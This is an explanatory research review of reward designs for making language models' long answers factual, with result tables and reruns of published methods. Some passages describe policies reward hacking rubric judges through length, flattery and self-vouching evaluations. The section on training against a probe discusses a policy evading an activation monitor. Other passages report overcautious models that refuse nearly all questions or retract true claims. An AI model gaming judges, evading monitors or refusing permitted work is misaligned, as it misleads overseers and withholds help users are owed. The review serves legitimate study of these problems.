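| Reward | Claims per answer | Fully grounded (%) | Estimated support per claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 44 | 92 |
| Grounding only | 4.6 | 81 | 96 |
| Soft mixture | 15.4 | 58 | 96 |
| Rubric only | 28.4 | 25 | 95 |

By this estimate, the rubric-only model was slightly more reliable per claim than the untrained one, and it had fewer flawless answers only because it wrote three times as much. The soft mixture was about as reliable per claim as grounding-only training, with more than three times as many claims. The estimate wrongly assumes that errors are independent and that answers have similar lengths. But Wang, Yang and colleagues observed that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the other two measures. Much of the apparent conflict between grounding and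 coverage may come from requiring long answers to be flawless.

A reader may still prefer the shorter answer, because if 95% of the claims in a 28-claim answer are supported, one or two are not, and the reader doesn't know which.

### Transfer to other tasks

The researchers also tested the models on two kinds of task that the training didn't cover. CL-bench gives a model new material to learn from and scores its answers against checklists. For creative writing, GPT-4.1 compared each text with one by a fixed baseline model, and the table gives the win rate.

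| Reward | Qwen, CL-bench | Qwen, creative writing | Llama, CL-bench | Llama, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding with general measures | 0.131 | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding and rubric | 0.135 | 0.180 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Soft mixture | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Rubric only | 0.159 | 0.376 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

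Grounding-only training made both models worse at both tasks. A model that has learned to leave out whatever it can't support will probably write thin fiction, even though fiction doesn't need support. Only the soft mixture reward improved grounding and both tasks on both models.

The evidence that the rubric itself helped is weaker. CL-bench also scores answers by checklist, so it measures something close to what the rubric rewarded. Among the Qwen versions, the one that wrote the most scored best on creative writing, and LLM judges may favor length. The Llama versions won so few creative-writing comparisons that the differences between them are hard to interpret.

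### Who checks the rubrics?

Wang, Yang and colleagues report no human review of the rubrics. They tested them in a pilot with 75 questions, in which the merged rubrics covered the content of answers by several other models. This suggests that the rubrics are broad, but it doesn't show that their points are true or that the required ones matter most. A point that only one model marks as essential becomes required, so merging protects against omissions but not against unnecessary requirements. For the 2,000 prompts without a document, the models generate the rubric from their own knowledge, and a false point would reward the policy for repeating it.

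The tests don't provide an independent check, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS also judged the final answers on the four main benchmarks. The two judges sometimes disagreed widely. For the Llama model trained on grounding with general measures, Gemini judged 16% of the biographies written from memory to be fully grounded, while GPT-OSS judged 41% to be.

Training can exploit a faulty rubric much as it exploits a faulty fact-checker. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

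score = true quality + bias + noise

and defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias during training. Long-windedness and flattery can both earn undeserved credit. So can an answer that vouches for its own quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which policies wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. It also cites warnings that gains measured by a model's own grading may disappear under a stronger judge, and that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the policy changes.

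*RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a policy that exploits the rubric, then repairs the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that a policy can't rely on a fixed template. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise one could score higher just because its criteria were easier. Neither method can add an important fact to the rubric if the rubric's writers didn't know it.

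### Checklists taken from retrieved pages

Wang, Ren and colleagues build each checklist from web pages instead of a model's memory. Their method, RioRAG, trains a policy that also reads those pages before answering. A language model lists the key points on each page, and a further step merges them into one checklist. When pages conflict, the merged point can state the disagreement, so the checklist for Genghis Khan could list his birth date as uncertain instead of giving a particular year.

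The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, reduced if the answer is too long:

reward = coverage × exp[−k × ((l − l₀) / τ)^m] for length l above l₀

where l₀ is the longest answer that escapes a penalty, and k, τ and m set how quickly the reward falls beyond it. Without this factor, the policy wrote ever longer answers although its reward hardly rose.

The formula doesn't penalize false claims, yet hallucinations were less common than with other training methods. On RAGChecker, a collection of questions with source documents, 20.9% of claims were hallucinations, compared with 27.8% for DPO. On LongFact, factual recall was 72.8%, compared with 62.8%. The policy's input included the pages, and the easiest way to cover a checklist drawn from them is to report what they contain. The estimates for FACTS Grounding fit this explanation, because a reward for coverage alone didn't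 seem to make individual claims less reliable there either.

A policy writing from memory has no source pages to draw on, so rewarding coverage would encourage it to guess. RioRAG also rewards an answer for repeating a page's mistake, and it weights every point on its checklist equally.

### Weighted claims in a medical model

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes a medical model with 235 billion parameters, far larger than the others in this section. The developers had found that rewarding rubric points led an earlier model to add ever rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. Their new reward subtracts a penalty for doubtful claims:

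reward = task score − λ × (weight of refuted or uncertain claims / weight of all claims)

A rubric gives the task score, which runs from 0 to 1. Before computing the penalty, the system groups claims that mean the same thing, so repeating a true claim in other words doesn't lower the fraction of claims that are false. Adding different true claims still lowers it. If 2 of 10 equally weighted claims are false, ten more true ones reduce the fraction from 0.2 to 0.1.

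Each claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The developers intend the weights to increase the penalty for errors in central diagnostic statements, but similarity doesn't measure clinical importance. A claim about a drug dose and a claim about drinking enough water would get similar weights if each closely matched the sentence it came from.

The factor λ depends on the task score. It is close to 0 when the score is below 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and close to 1 above 0.95. The policy can therefore learn to give useful answers before false claims reduce its reward much. However, when an answer contains many errors, a higher task score can lower the reward. If 30% of the claims by weight are refuted or uncertain, a task score of 0.80 gives a reward of 0.78, while a task score of 0.90 gives 0.62. This can't happen if the share is below 8%, which is about what the model's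 share was without the penalty.

| Baichuan-M3 | HealthBench score | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factuality penalty | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| With it | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

The penalty nearly halved both kinds of doubtful claim and lowered the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by about one point. In a separate comparison, a constant penalty reduced hallucinations about as much but lowered the HealthBench score severely. This supports the design as a whole, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the changing λ, so the weights may contribute little. The evaluation of claims also used a more careful version of the fact-checking system from training, with live searches and GPT-5 to extract the claims, so the two versions may share some errors.

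Baichuan's rubrics get more human review than those in *From Refuse to Richness*. A model searches high-scoring answers for hidden defects and drafts new criteria to catch them, and medical experts approve or reject the drafts. The developers add a criterion only if the policy often violates it, and remove it once violations have nearly stopped. This takes experts' time throughout training, which few groups working on general questions could provide.

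The developers also probed the model's knowledge directly and compared its claims with what it appeared to believe. After training with the penalty, 44.9% of its refuted claims matched those beliefs, a larger share than before. They concluded that the training had mainly stopped the model from contradicting what it already knew and had taught it few new facts.

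## Rewards drawn from what the model already knows

Baichuan's developers concluded that factuality training mainly stops a model from contradicting its own knowledge. If they are right, a trainer could directly reward answers that state what the model knows and leave out what it doesn't. Scoring such an answer would require no web search, so it could be fast enough for online training, and the policy would no longer lose reward because a search engine had failed to find a page.

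### Truth, belief and confidence

A reward of this kind measures what a model believes, which may not be true. Here, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true however someone asks about it. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the claim. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and the same holds at other confidence levels.

Suppose an early website wrongly said that Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer from the earlier example, was born in Malmö instead of Lund, and dozens of other pages copied the mistake. A model trained on those pages might answer "Malmö" every time, with 95% confidence, and a second model trained on the same pages would give the same answer. This can happen even if the model is well calibrated, because 5% of the claims a calibrated model makes with 95% confidence are false.

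| Claim | True? | Does the model believe it? | Effect of rewarding belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist designed the Norrvik Bridge | Yes | Yes | Encourages a true claim |
| Lindqvist was born in Malmö | No | Yes | Encourages a false claim |
| Lindqvist trained in Stockholm | Yes | No | Discourages a true claim |
| Lindqvist won a Nobel Prize | No | No | Discourages a false claim |

The third case does less harm than the second. A model that doesn't know where Lindqvist trained could only guess, and the fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest that training a model to state facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more.

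### A checklist of what the base model can say

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, start from a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Their method, KLCF, prepares its rewards before training:

1. The base model answers each of about 13,000 prompts eight times.
2. A smaller model splits the answers into claims.
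3. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, compares each claim with retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. A filter takes the supported claims for each prompt and removes duplicates and unimportant points. The remaining facts, 11 per prompt on average, form a checklist.

Li and colleagues also use the labels to train a truthfulness reward model, fine-tuning a copy of the base model to tell supported claims from refuted ones without looking anything up. For the 14-billion-parameter version, only 26,000 of the 693,000 claims were refuted, so they used each refuted claim three times and discarded most of the supported ones. They also left out of the training data the 115,000 claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, which probably include many of the obscure details that models tend to invent.

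During training, the main part of the reward is

reward = ¼ × recall + ¼ × precision + ½ × truthfulness

Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision is the number of checklist facts the answer states correctly divided by the number it either states correctly or contradicts. Truthfulness is the reward model's average score for all the claims in the answer. The reward also includes smaller terms for format, length and general quality.

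Suppose a checklist has ten facts. A full answer states six of them, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims have an average truthfulness of 0.90. A cautious answer states only one fact, with a truthfulness of 0.98. The full answer earns a higher reward, 0.81 compared with 0.77, though the cautious answer would score higher on truthfulness alone.

This method does its outside verification before training. It checks 693,000 claims in advance, about as many as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would have had to check during their whole online run, by the earlier estimate. But the resulting labels can support a much longer run. With two passes over the prompts and eight rollouts per prompt in each pass, KLCF scores about 210,000 answers, 13 times as many as that run did. Scoring takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore with searches. The preparation takes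 about 20 hours, which the faster scoring makes up for after about 80 steps.

Li and colleagues say the prepared material can be reused permanently, even for models of other sizes. But a checklist made from one model's answers describes what that model knows, and in their experiments they built separate checklists for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Saying more without becoming less accurate

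The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. LongWiki consists of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and its recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. The win rate comes from LongFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training from the base model | Precision on biographies (%) | Precision on LongWiki (%) | Recall on LongWiki (%) | Win rate over base model (%) |
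|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| FActScore as reward | 54.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |

The truthfulness reward alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall. The checklist alone kept recall high but hardly improved precision on biographies and slightly lowered it on LongWiki. Combining them beat the base model on all these measures. Precision on biographies also rose by 18 points at 7 billion parameters and by 19 points at 32 billion, which makes this one of the few factuality results for models with more than 14 billion parameters.

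The base model is a weak baseline, however. Its responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training, which helps explain the trained model's 95% win rate. The instruction-tuned version, with no factuality training, already had a precision of 61.1% on biographies. When Li and colleagues started from that version instead, precision rose by only 2 to 4 points on biographies, LongWiki and LongFact. Recall rose much more, from 54.8% to 70.8% on LongWiki. In that setting, KLCF mainly trained the model to state more of what it knew without losing precision.

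The checklist may not be essential to this. One comparison, starting from a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, tested KLCF against a FActScore reward with a simple bonus for the number of claims. On LongWiki, the combined precision and recall score rose from 0.494 before training to 0.610 with the bonus and 0.651 with KLCF. On LongFact, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.685 with the bonus and 0.692 with KLCF. KLCF's clearer advantage over the bonus is therefore its speed.

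The same comparison gives some support to online training. DPO with KLCF's rewards reached 58.4% precision on LongWiki, close to the online version's 59.7%, but its recall was 50.5%, compared with 66.3% for the online version.

These scores are not fully independent of the training. Qwen2.5-72B labeled the claims before training and judged them in the final tests, mostly against the same copy of Wikipedia, so a consistent mistake would affect both the training and the scores. Amatya and colleagues have not rerun KLCF either.

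### Rewards read from inside the model

A model may have learned more about whether a claim is true than its text reveals. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, therefore use the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They read these with probes, small networks trained to detect one property, such as whether a claim is likely to be false. Working at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

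Their training loop works as follows:

1. The policy writes a long answer.
2. One probe finds the phrases that make a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If that probability is at least 0.7, a separate prompt shows the policy the claim and asks whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. The policy writes 32 responses, and a further probe scores each retraction or correction to give the reward.

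A successful correction can receive a reward of up to 0.95, but a retraction can receive at most about 0.62 because the recipe multiplies retraction scores by 0.65. A retraction that the probe scores at 0.9 receives 0.585, so a correction is worth attempting only if its expected reward is higher. The recipe also adjusts a penalty on retractions during training to keep them near 40% of the total.

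The knowledge for training the probes came from outside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, used web search to label about 5 million claims in 77,000 answers by the original Gemma. It checked each claim twice and treated it as undecided if the two verdicts differed. It then graded about 660,000 attempted corrections and retractions.

The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 to compute. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 3.5 cents per response, which is about 90 times as much. But the $3,818 covers only the rewards. Grading the 660,000 responses beforehand would have cost about $23,000 at 3.5 cents each, and labeling the claims took about a million more calls with web search. With these costs included, the method would still be much less expensive than using Gemini throughout, but the difference for a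 single training run would be less than 90-fold.

### What the 58% reduction includes

Prasad and colleagues report that their system is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model. This figure is for the trained policy combined with the probes, which keep running while people use the model. Whenever a probe flags a claim, the system inserts a correction or retraction into the answer, and the policy continues writing from there. In best-of-32 sampling, the policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system chooses the action that most of them take, then the response with the highest probe score.

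The table separates these parts. The second and fourth figures are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| System | Reduction in hallucinated claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained policy, no probes | 10 |
| Original model, one response, inserted | 31 |
| Trained policy, best of 32, not inserted | 31 |
| Trained policy, one response, inserted | 57 |
| Trained policy, best of 32, inserted | 58 |

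Best-of-32 sampling adds only about one point, while inserting the responses accounts for 35 of the 58 points. After a correction appears in the text, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, even though it was not trained to write with such insertions. Another 13 points come from resolving the flagged claims themselves. The formula counts a retracted claim as resolved, although the reader still sees it before the retraction.

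Only the remaining 10% is comparable with the other results in this report, which measure what a trained model writes by itself. False claims per answer fell from about 17.5 to 15.8. The gain is modest but interesting because the reward applied only to responses to flagged claims, not to the original answers.

Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded responses, without reinforcement learning, reduced hallucination by 39% when the probes were running and responses were inserted. Without the probes, the fine-tuned model hallucinated as much as before. Prasad and colleagues evaluated this version only once.

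### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A policy that is unsure of a claim can also state it along with its doubt. Rewards for short questions can teach a model to refuse, but a long answer can contain both certain and doubtful sentences. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for an answer is

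reward = λ × average over sentences of { 1 + [f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)] / R }

Here c is the model's stated confidence in the sentence, f is a checker's score for its factual accuracy, and λ and R set the scale. The reward rises with c when f is 1, because only log c counts, and falls with c when f is 0, because only log(1 − c) counts.

To see why this encourages honesty, suppose a sentence has a 70% chance of being true, and f is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The expected value of the part in square brackets is

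0.7 log c + 0.3 log(1 − c)

This expression is −0.69 when c is 0.5, −0.61 when c is 0.7, and −0.76 when c is 0.9. For any probability p, it is highest when c equals p. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) had used a reward with the same property for the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given.

The reward doesn't directly penalize hallucination. A sentence that the model is 98% sure is false can earn as much as one it is 98% sure is true, provided the model states the right confidence for each. Sentences with an even chance of being true earn the least. A policy could therefore raise its reward by avoiding uncertain claims, or by writing obvious falsehoods and giving them a confidence score of 0. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for informativeness and report that the answers kept their length and accuracy.

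They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildHallucinations and tested it on that dataset and two others. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and measured accuracy, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better.

| Method | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ, which compares several sampled answers | 14.5 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
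| Fine-tuning only | 8.9 | 16.6 | 19.4 |
| GRPO | 6.0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| DPO | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10.3 |

Both GRPO and DPO made the confidence scores much more accurate, and online training had no clear advantage. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GRPO, because DPO was trained on GPT-4o's labels. Those would have cost too much during online training, so GRPO used a copy of the policy's original model for checking. When DPO was trained on labels from such a copy, it did slightly worse but still beat LUQ.

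Confidence scores can help a reader decide which sentences to check, or let a program hide sentences that score below a threshold. But if the model has mistakenly learned that Lindqvist was born in Malmö, it may well give that sentence a 10.

### What happens to false beliefs

Li and colleagues acknowledge that using the base model's knowledge as a standard could reinforce its mistakes, but say they correct for this by using Wikipedia to train the truthfulness reward model. This protects the checklist fairly well, because a claim that contradicts Wikipedia can't enter it. If all eight sampled answers placed Lindqvist's birth in Malmö and Wikipedia listed Lund, the checklist would omit her birthplace. The policy would gain no recall by stating the error, but it wouldn't learn the right answer either.

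The truthfulness reward model offers less protection. On a balanced test, the 14-billion-parameter version was 83.5% accurate, while its base model, with a few examples in the prompt and no further training, was 81.0% accurate. The labels from Wikipedia added only 2.5 points, so most of the reward model's ability to judge claims came from what the base model already knew. The reward model will probably share many of the policy's false beliefs, especially about subjects outside its training prompts.

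Li and colleagues also say that they aim only to make the model express honestly what it has learned, not to teach it new facts. They present this as a trade-off between honesty and correctness.

Probes have a similar limit. If a model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact, a probe may be unable to tell them apart from the model's activations. In the full system, the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations. Some of those they missed may be confident errors and others may be ordinary probe failures, but the paper doesn't separate the two. Of the false claims the probes caught, the policy successfully corrected only 22% and retracted another 36%. It often lacked the fact needed for a correction.

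Still, the activations seem to contain more information than the model can express as a judgment. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 responses from the untrained Gemma for each flagged claim. Choosing among them with the probes resolved about 34% of the hallucinations, compared with about 22% when using Gemma's own written ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training with Gemma's ratings as the reward made the policy hallucinate more.

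### Does the model become timid?

Rewarding only the claims a model is confident in can leave its answers with very little information. This happened with KLCF's truthfulness reward and with another method that Li and colleagues tested, which uses a model's own estimates of whether its claims are true. The second method lowered recall on LongFact from 0.614 to 0.232 and raised precision by only about 3 points. But Intuitor, which rewards a model's internal confidence in its output, raised precision on LongWiki from 53.2% to 58.0% and left recall unchanged. KLCF uses a checklist to keep answers from leaving out too much, and the recall results suggest that it works.

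Prasad and colleagues counted claims to check whether the trained policy had reduced hallucinations by saying less. It had not, since it made 63.4 claims per answer and the original model made 63.6. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. They also had Gemini compare 1,000 pairs of answers without inserted corrections, and it chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

The policy did become overcautious about flagged claims. After 60 training steps, it correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught and corrected fewer than 3%. The penalty on retractions reversed this, and corrections became more common. But the trained policy also abandoned nearly every true claim that a probe had flagged by mistake, about one per answer, whereas the original model had maintained more than a third of them. This is unsurprising, since the published reward rules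 specify rewards for corrections and retractions but none for maintaining a claim.

One such mistake can ruin an answer. In a reply about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy wrongly retracted a statement by claiming not to know the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. About 3% of answers went wrong this way. Prasad and colleagues expect that a more capable model, trained with the insertions in place, would solve the problem.

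### Training against a probe

A probe used as a reward can also stop working if it reads the policy's own activations. The policy could earn more reward by becoming more accurate, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer recognizes false claims. In the second case, developers would also lose a way to monitor the model.

Prasad and colleagues address this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which takes the policy's text as input. The policy can then influence the reward only through what it writes, not by changing its own activations. It might still learn wording that makes the probe score a bad correction highly, as can happen with an ordinary reward model.

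This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Gemini's grades improved during training, and the share of caught hallucinations that a single response resolved rose from 17% to 52%. The reward probes also remained useful on the trained policy. Best-of-32 sampling resolved about 55% of caught hallucinations whether the probes read the policy's activations or the original model's. However, the probes were also trained on Gemini's labels, so the test could miss errors that Gemini and the probes share. The run lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimization might teach the policy to evade the probes.

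Probes can keep working after training changes a model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on models that had gone through ordinary further training, which gave them no incentive to evade the probes. The direction that represented harmfulness had turned by up to 35 degrees, but the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, so a trainer who flags claims scoring above 0.7 would need to recheck that threshold on new material.

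*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies models that do have this incentive. It uses probes, either frozen or updated as the model changes, to reward safer and more honest behavior, and tests whether the unwanted property is still detectable. It concludes that such training can preserve monitoring. Updating the probe might help with factuality too, but a probe for false claims would need fresh labels for the policy's new answers, and someone would have to check the claims in those answers against outside evidence.

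## Whether the reported gains hold up in independent tests

In most experiments so far, the researchers who designed a method also tested it, using a model, questions and a checker they had chosen. Two papers from 2026 retested methods that other researchers had designed. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reran two rewards as baselines for a new method. In October, Amatya and colleagues published reruns of five methods. They are fairly neutral testers because they had no competing method. Both groups found much smaller improvements in factual precision than the original papers had reported.

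### Five methods in their original setups

Amatya and colleagues reran three online methods (KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO) and two offline ones (FLAME and FactAlign). They first tried to repeat each method as its paper describes it, using the developers' code, data and trained models where available. They also wrote to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released material, but only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing.

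None of the five results reproduced in full. Only figures in the same row of the table are comparable.

| Method and model size | Measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, 70 billion | Precision gain over ordinary training, biographies | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, 70 billion | Win rate over ordinary training (%) | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| FactAlign, 2 billion | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
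| KnowRL, 7 billion, released model | SimpleQA score (%) | 1.9 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 5.7 |
| FactGRPO, 8 billion | Precision on biographies (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FAITH, 8 billion, without its final stage | Average precision gain, short questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures may come from differences between the reruns and the original methods. FLAME's developers never released their reward models, and OpenAI has retired the judge they used, so Amatya and colleagues had to substitute for both. They can't tell whether the substitutes caused the lower win rate. Their FactAlign run left out general preference data that the original recipe included, and they attribute the missing gain to this. FactAlign's released model did beat the model it started from. They ran FAITH without its final stage, which looks up evidence, because the data for that stage arrived too late. The published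 gain with that stage was about ten points.

KnowRL's score reproduced, but the model had not become better at answering questions. The score counts only the questions a model attempts, so it rose even though the trained model gave fewer correct answers. Out of 500 questions, the original model attempted 449 and got 9 right (2.0%), while the trained model attempted 35 and got 2 right (5.7%).

Training with KnowRL was also fragile. The released code sets a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. In every run that used the higher rate or skipped the initial fine-tuning, the policy ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. With the paper's learning rate and the initial fine-tuning, it refused about 0.2%.

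The FactGRPO rerun matters most for online training, but it was a weak test. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original run. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the whole model, while the rerun trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, and kept the model's own parameters fixed. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training does, but the rerun kept the original rate, so the policy may have changed even less than would be expected from 400 steps. The average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80. Amatya and colleagues predicted before testing that the gain would be far below the published one, and they say the run tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method itself.

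### Five methods on one model

The original papers used different models and tests, so their results can't show which method is best. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested every version the same way. The table shows results on biographies, general factual instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. The F1@K column gives scores for biographies, with K set to 20 and only claims relevant to the prompt counted.

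| Training | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies (%) | F1@K, relevant claims (%) | Precision, general (%) | TruthfulQA correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 23.1 |
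| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 17.0 |

No method clearly beat the untrained model, although the tests found two statistically significant gains on long answers. With irrelevant claims removed, FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2%, against the untrained model's 28.3%, but FAITH's answers were usually only a word or two long. FactGRPO's F1@K was 1.7 points higher than the untrained model's with K set to 20, but the gain was not significant with K set to 23.

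The tests were sensitive enough to detect KnowRL's seven-point loss of precision on biographies, so they would probably have detected a gain of that size too, though they could have missed smaller ones. They would certainly have detected gains of 20 points, like those reported in the original FactGRPO paper. When the evidence came from Wikipedia instead of the web, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's.

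Amatya and colleagues also report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant. Some of these biographies resembled the answer about Leon Wildes. They had accidentally left the relevance term out of their first run. In that run, an answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez earned 0.93 for factual precision, although it mostly explained what garden designers do.

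But these answers don't show that training made the model worse in this respect. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36% was the lowest share and 46% the highest. FactGRPO's biographies contained an average of 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On general instructions, FactGRPO averaged 4.4 and the untrained model 4.0. The true numbers are probably lower, because the automatic relevance filter removes too many claims.

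### How much did the training change?

Most of the large changes in the table came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped from 41.6% to 23.6% during fine-tuning and was 23.1% after reinforcement learning. FAITH's fine-tuning used short answers as examples and cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, where it stayed after reinforcement learning.

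For the four methods with a separate fine-tuning stage, the next stage changed precision and F1@K by less than three points, and none of the differences was significant. Amatya and colleagues think fine-tuning had already set the format and length of the answers, which left little for the next stage to change. Another possibility is that the next stage was too short.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's answers scored lower than the untrained model's on FLAME's own reward, and KnowRL's answers scored about the same as the untrained model's on KnowRL's own reward. They conclude that the rewards favor length, format or brevity over factuality. But if training barely raises the reward it was designed to raise, the results are weak evidence of what would happen if training did raise it.

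The whole benchmark used about 140 GPU-hours of training, less than two hours on the 72 GPUs that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used. Each method had only one run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The benchmark also used an unusual version of FLAME, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama learned from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2's answers, left over from the earlier rerun, instead of its own. Those answers may have contained facts that the smaller model had not learned.

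### Two rewards on five models

Luo and colleagues tested the three-term reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used five of the six benchmarks from the original test of the three-term reward, and GPT-5 extracted and checked the claims. The table shows the averages for two of the models and includes the new supervised method.

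| Model and training | F1 | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 65.6 | 60.2 | 79.4 |
| Three-term reward | 65.2 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| Binary reward | 65.8 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Supervised method | 69.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 61.5 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Three-term reward | 68.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Binary reward | 68.1 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Supervised method | 71.8 | 70.4 | 79.0 |

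Online training left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged and raised Llama's F1 by more than six points. Llama's gain came entirely from recall. It stated more supported facts, but the share of its claims that were unsupported stayed at about 37%. Across all five models, the two rewards changed average precision by between −2.0 and +2.4 points.

The two rewards also produced similar results, with F1 scores within 0.7 points of each other on every model. The binary reward gives no extra credit for adding facts, yet it raised Llama's recall by 13 points, slightly more than the three-term reward did. Something the runs had in common may therefore have mattered more than the reward. One candidate is the preliminary fine-tuning that taught the Llama models to reason before answering, as the Qwen3 models already did.

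The baselines differed from the original recipes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had used Dr. GRPO with the three-term reward, but Luo and colleagues used the original GRPO. They also don't report the number of training steps or the reward weights, so readers can't judge whether the comparison was fair.

### A supervised method that scored higher

The method that Luo and colleagues propose teaches a model to mark doubtful steps in its reasoning and leave them out of its answer. They prepare the training data in advance:

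1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each of 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence counts as reliable if enough of its claims have support (a threshold of 40 to 50% worked best) and as unreliable otherwise. Sentences with nothing to check get a separate label.
3. GPT-5 revises the answer. It keeps what rests on reliable sentences, softens or removes what rests on unreliable ones, and has instructions to add nothing new.
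4. The model learns, by ordinary fine-tuning, to write the labelled reasoning followed by the revised answer.

After training, the model labels its own reasoning as it writes, without searching. If its reasoning includes the claim that the engineer Marta Lindqvist was born in Malmö but the model marks that claim as unreliable, it should leave her birthplace out of the answer.

Both the labels and the revised answers contributed to the gain. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the average F1 was 67.5 before training. It rose to 68.0 when the model learned the labels but kept the original answers, 69.7 with the revised answers but no labels, and 73.1 with both.

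The comparison with online training is uneven because GPT-5 helped write the training answers. In a sample of 1,000, its revisions raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Its instructions were to pay particular attention to dates, names and numbers, so it may have used its own knowledge to remove errors that the labels had missed. When Luo and colleagues checked for added information, GPT-5 judged that 96% of the revised answers contained nothing new, but that check wouldn't show whether its knowledge had guided what it removed. GPT-5 also checked the answers in the final tests, so the method may have benefited from matching its preferences.

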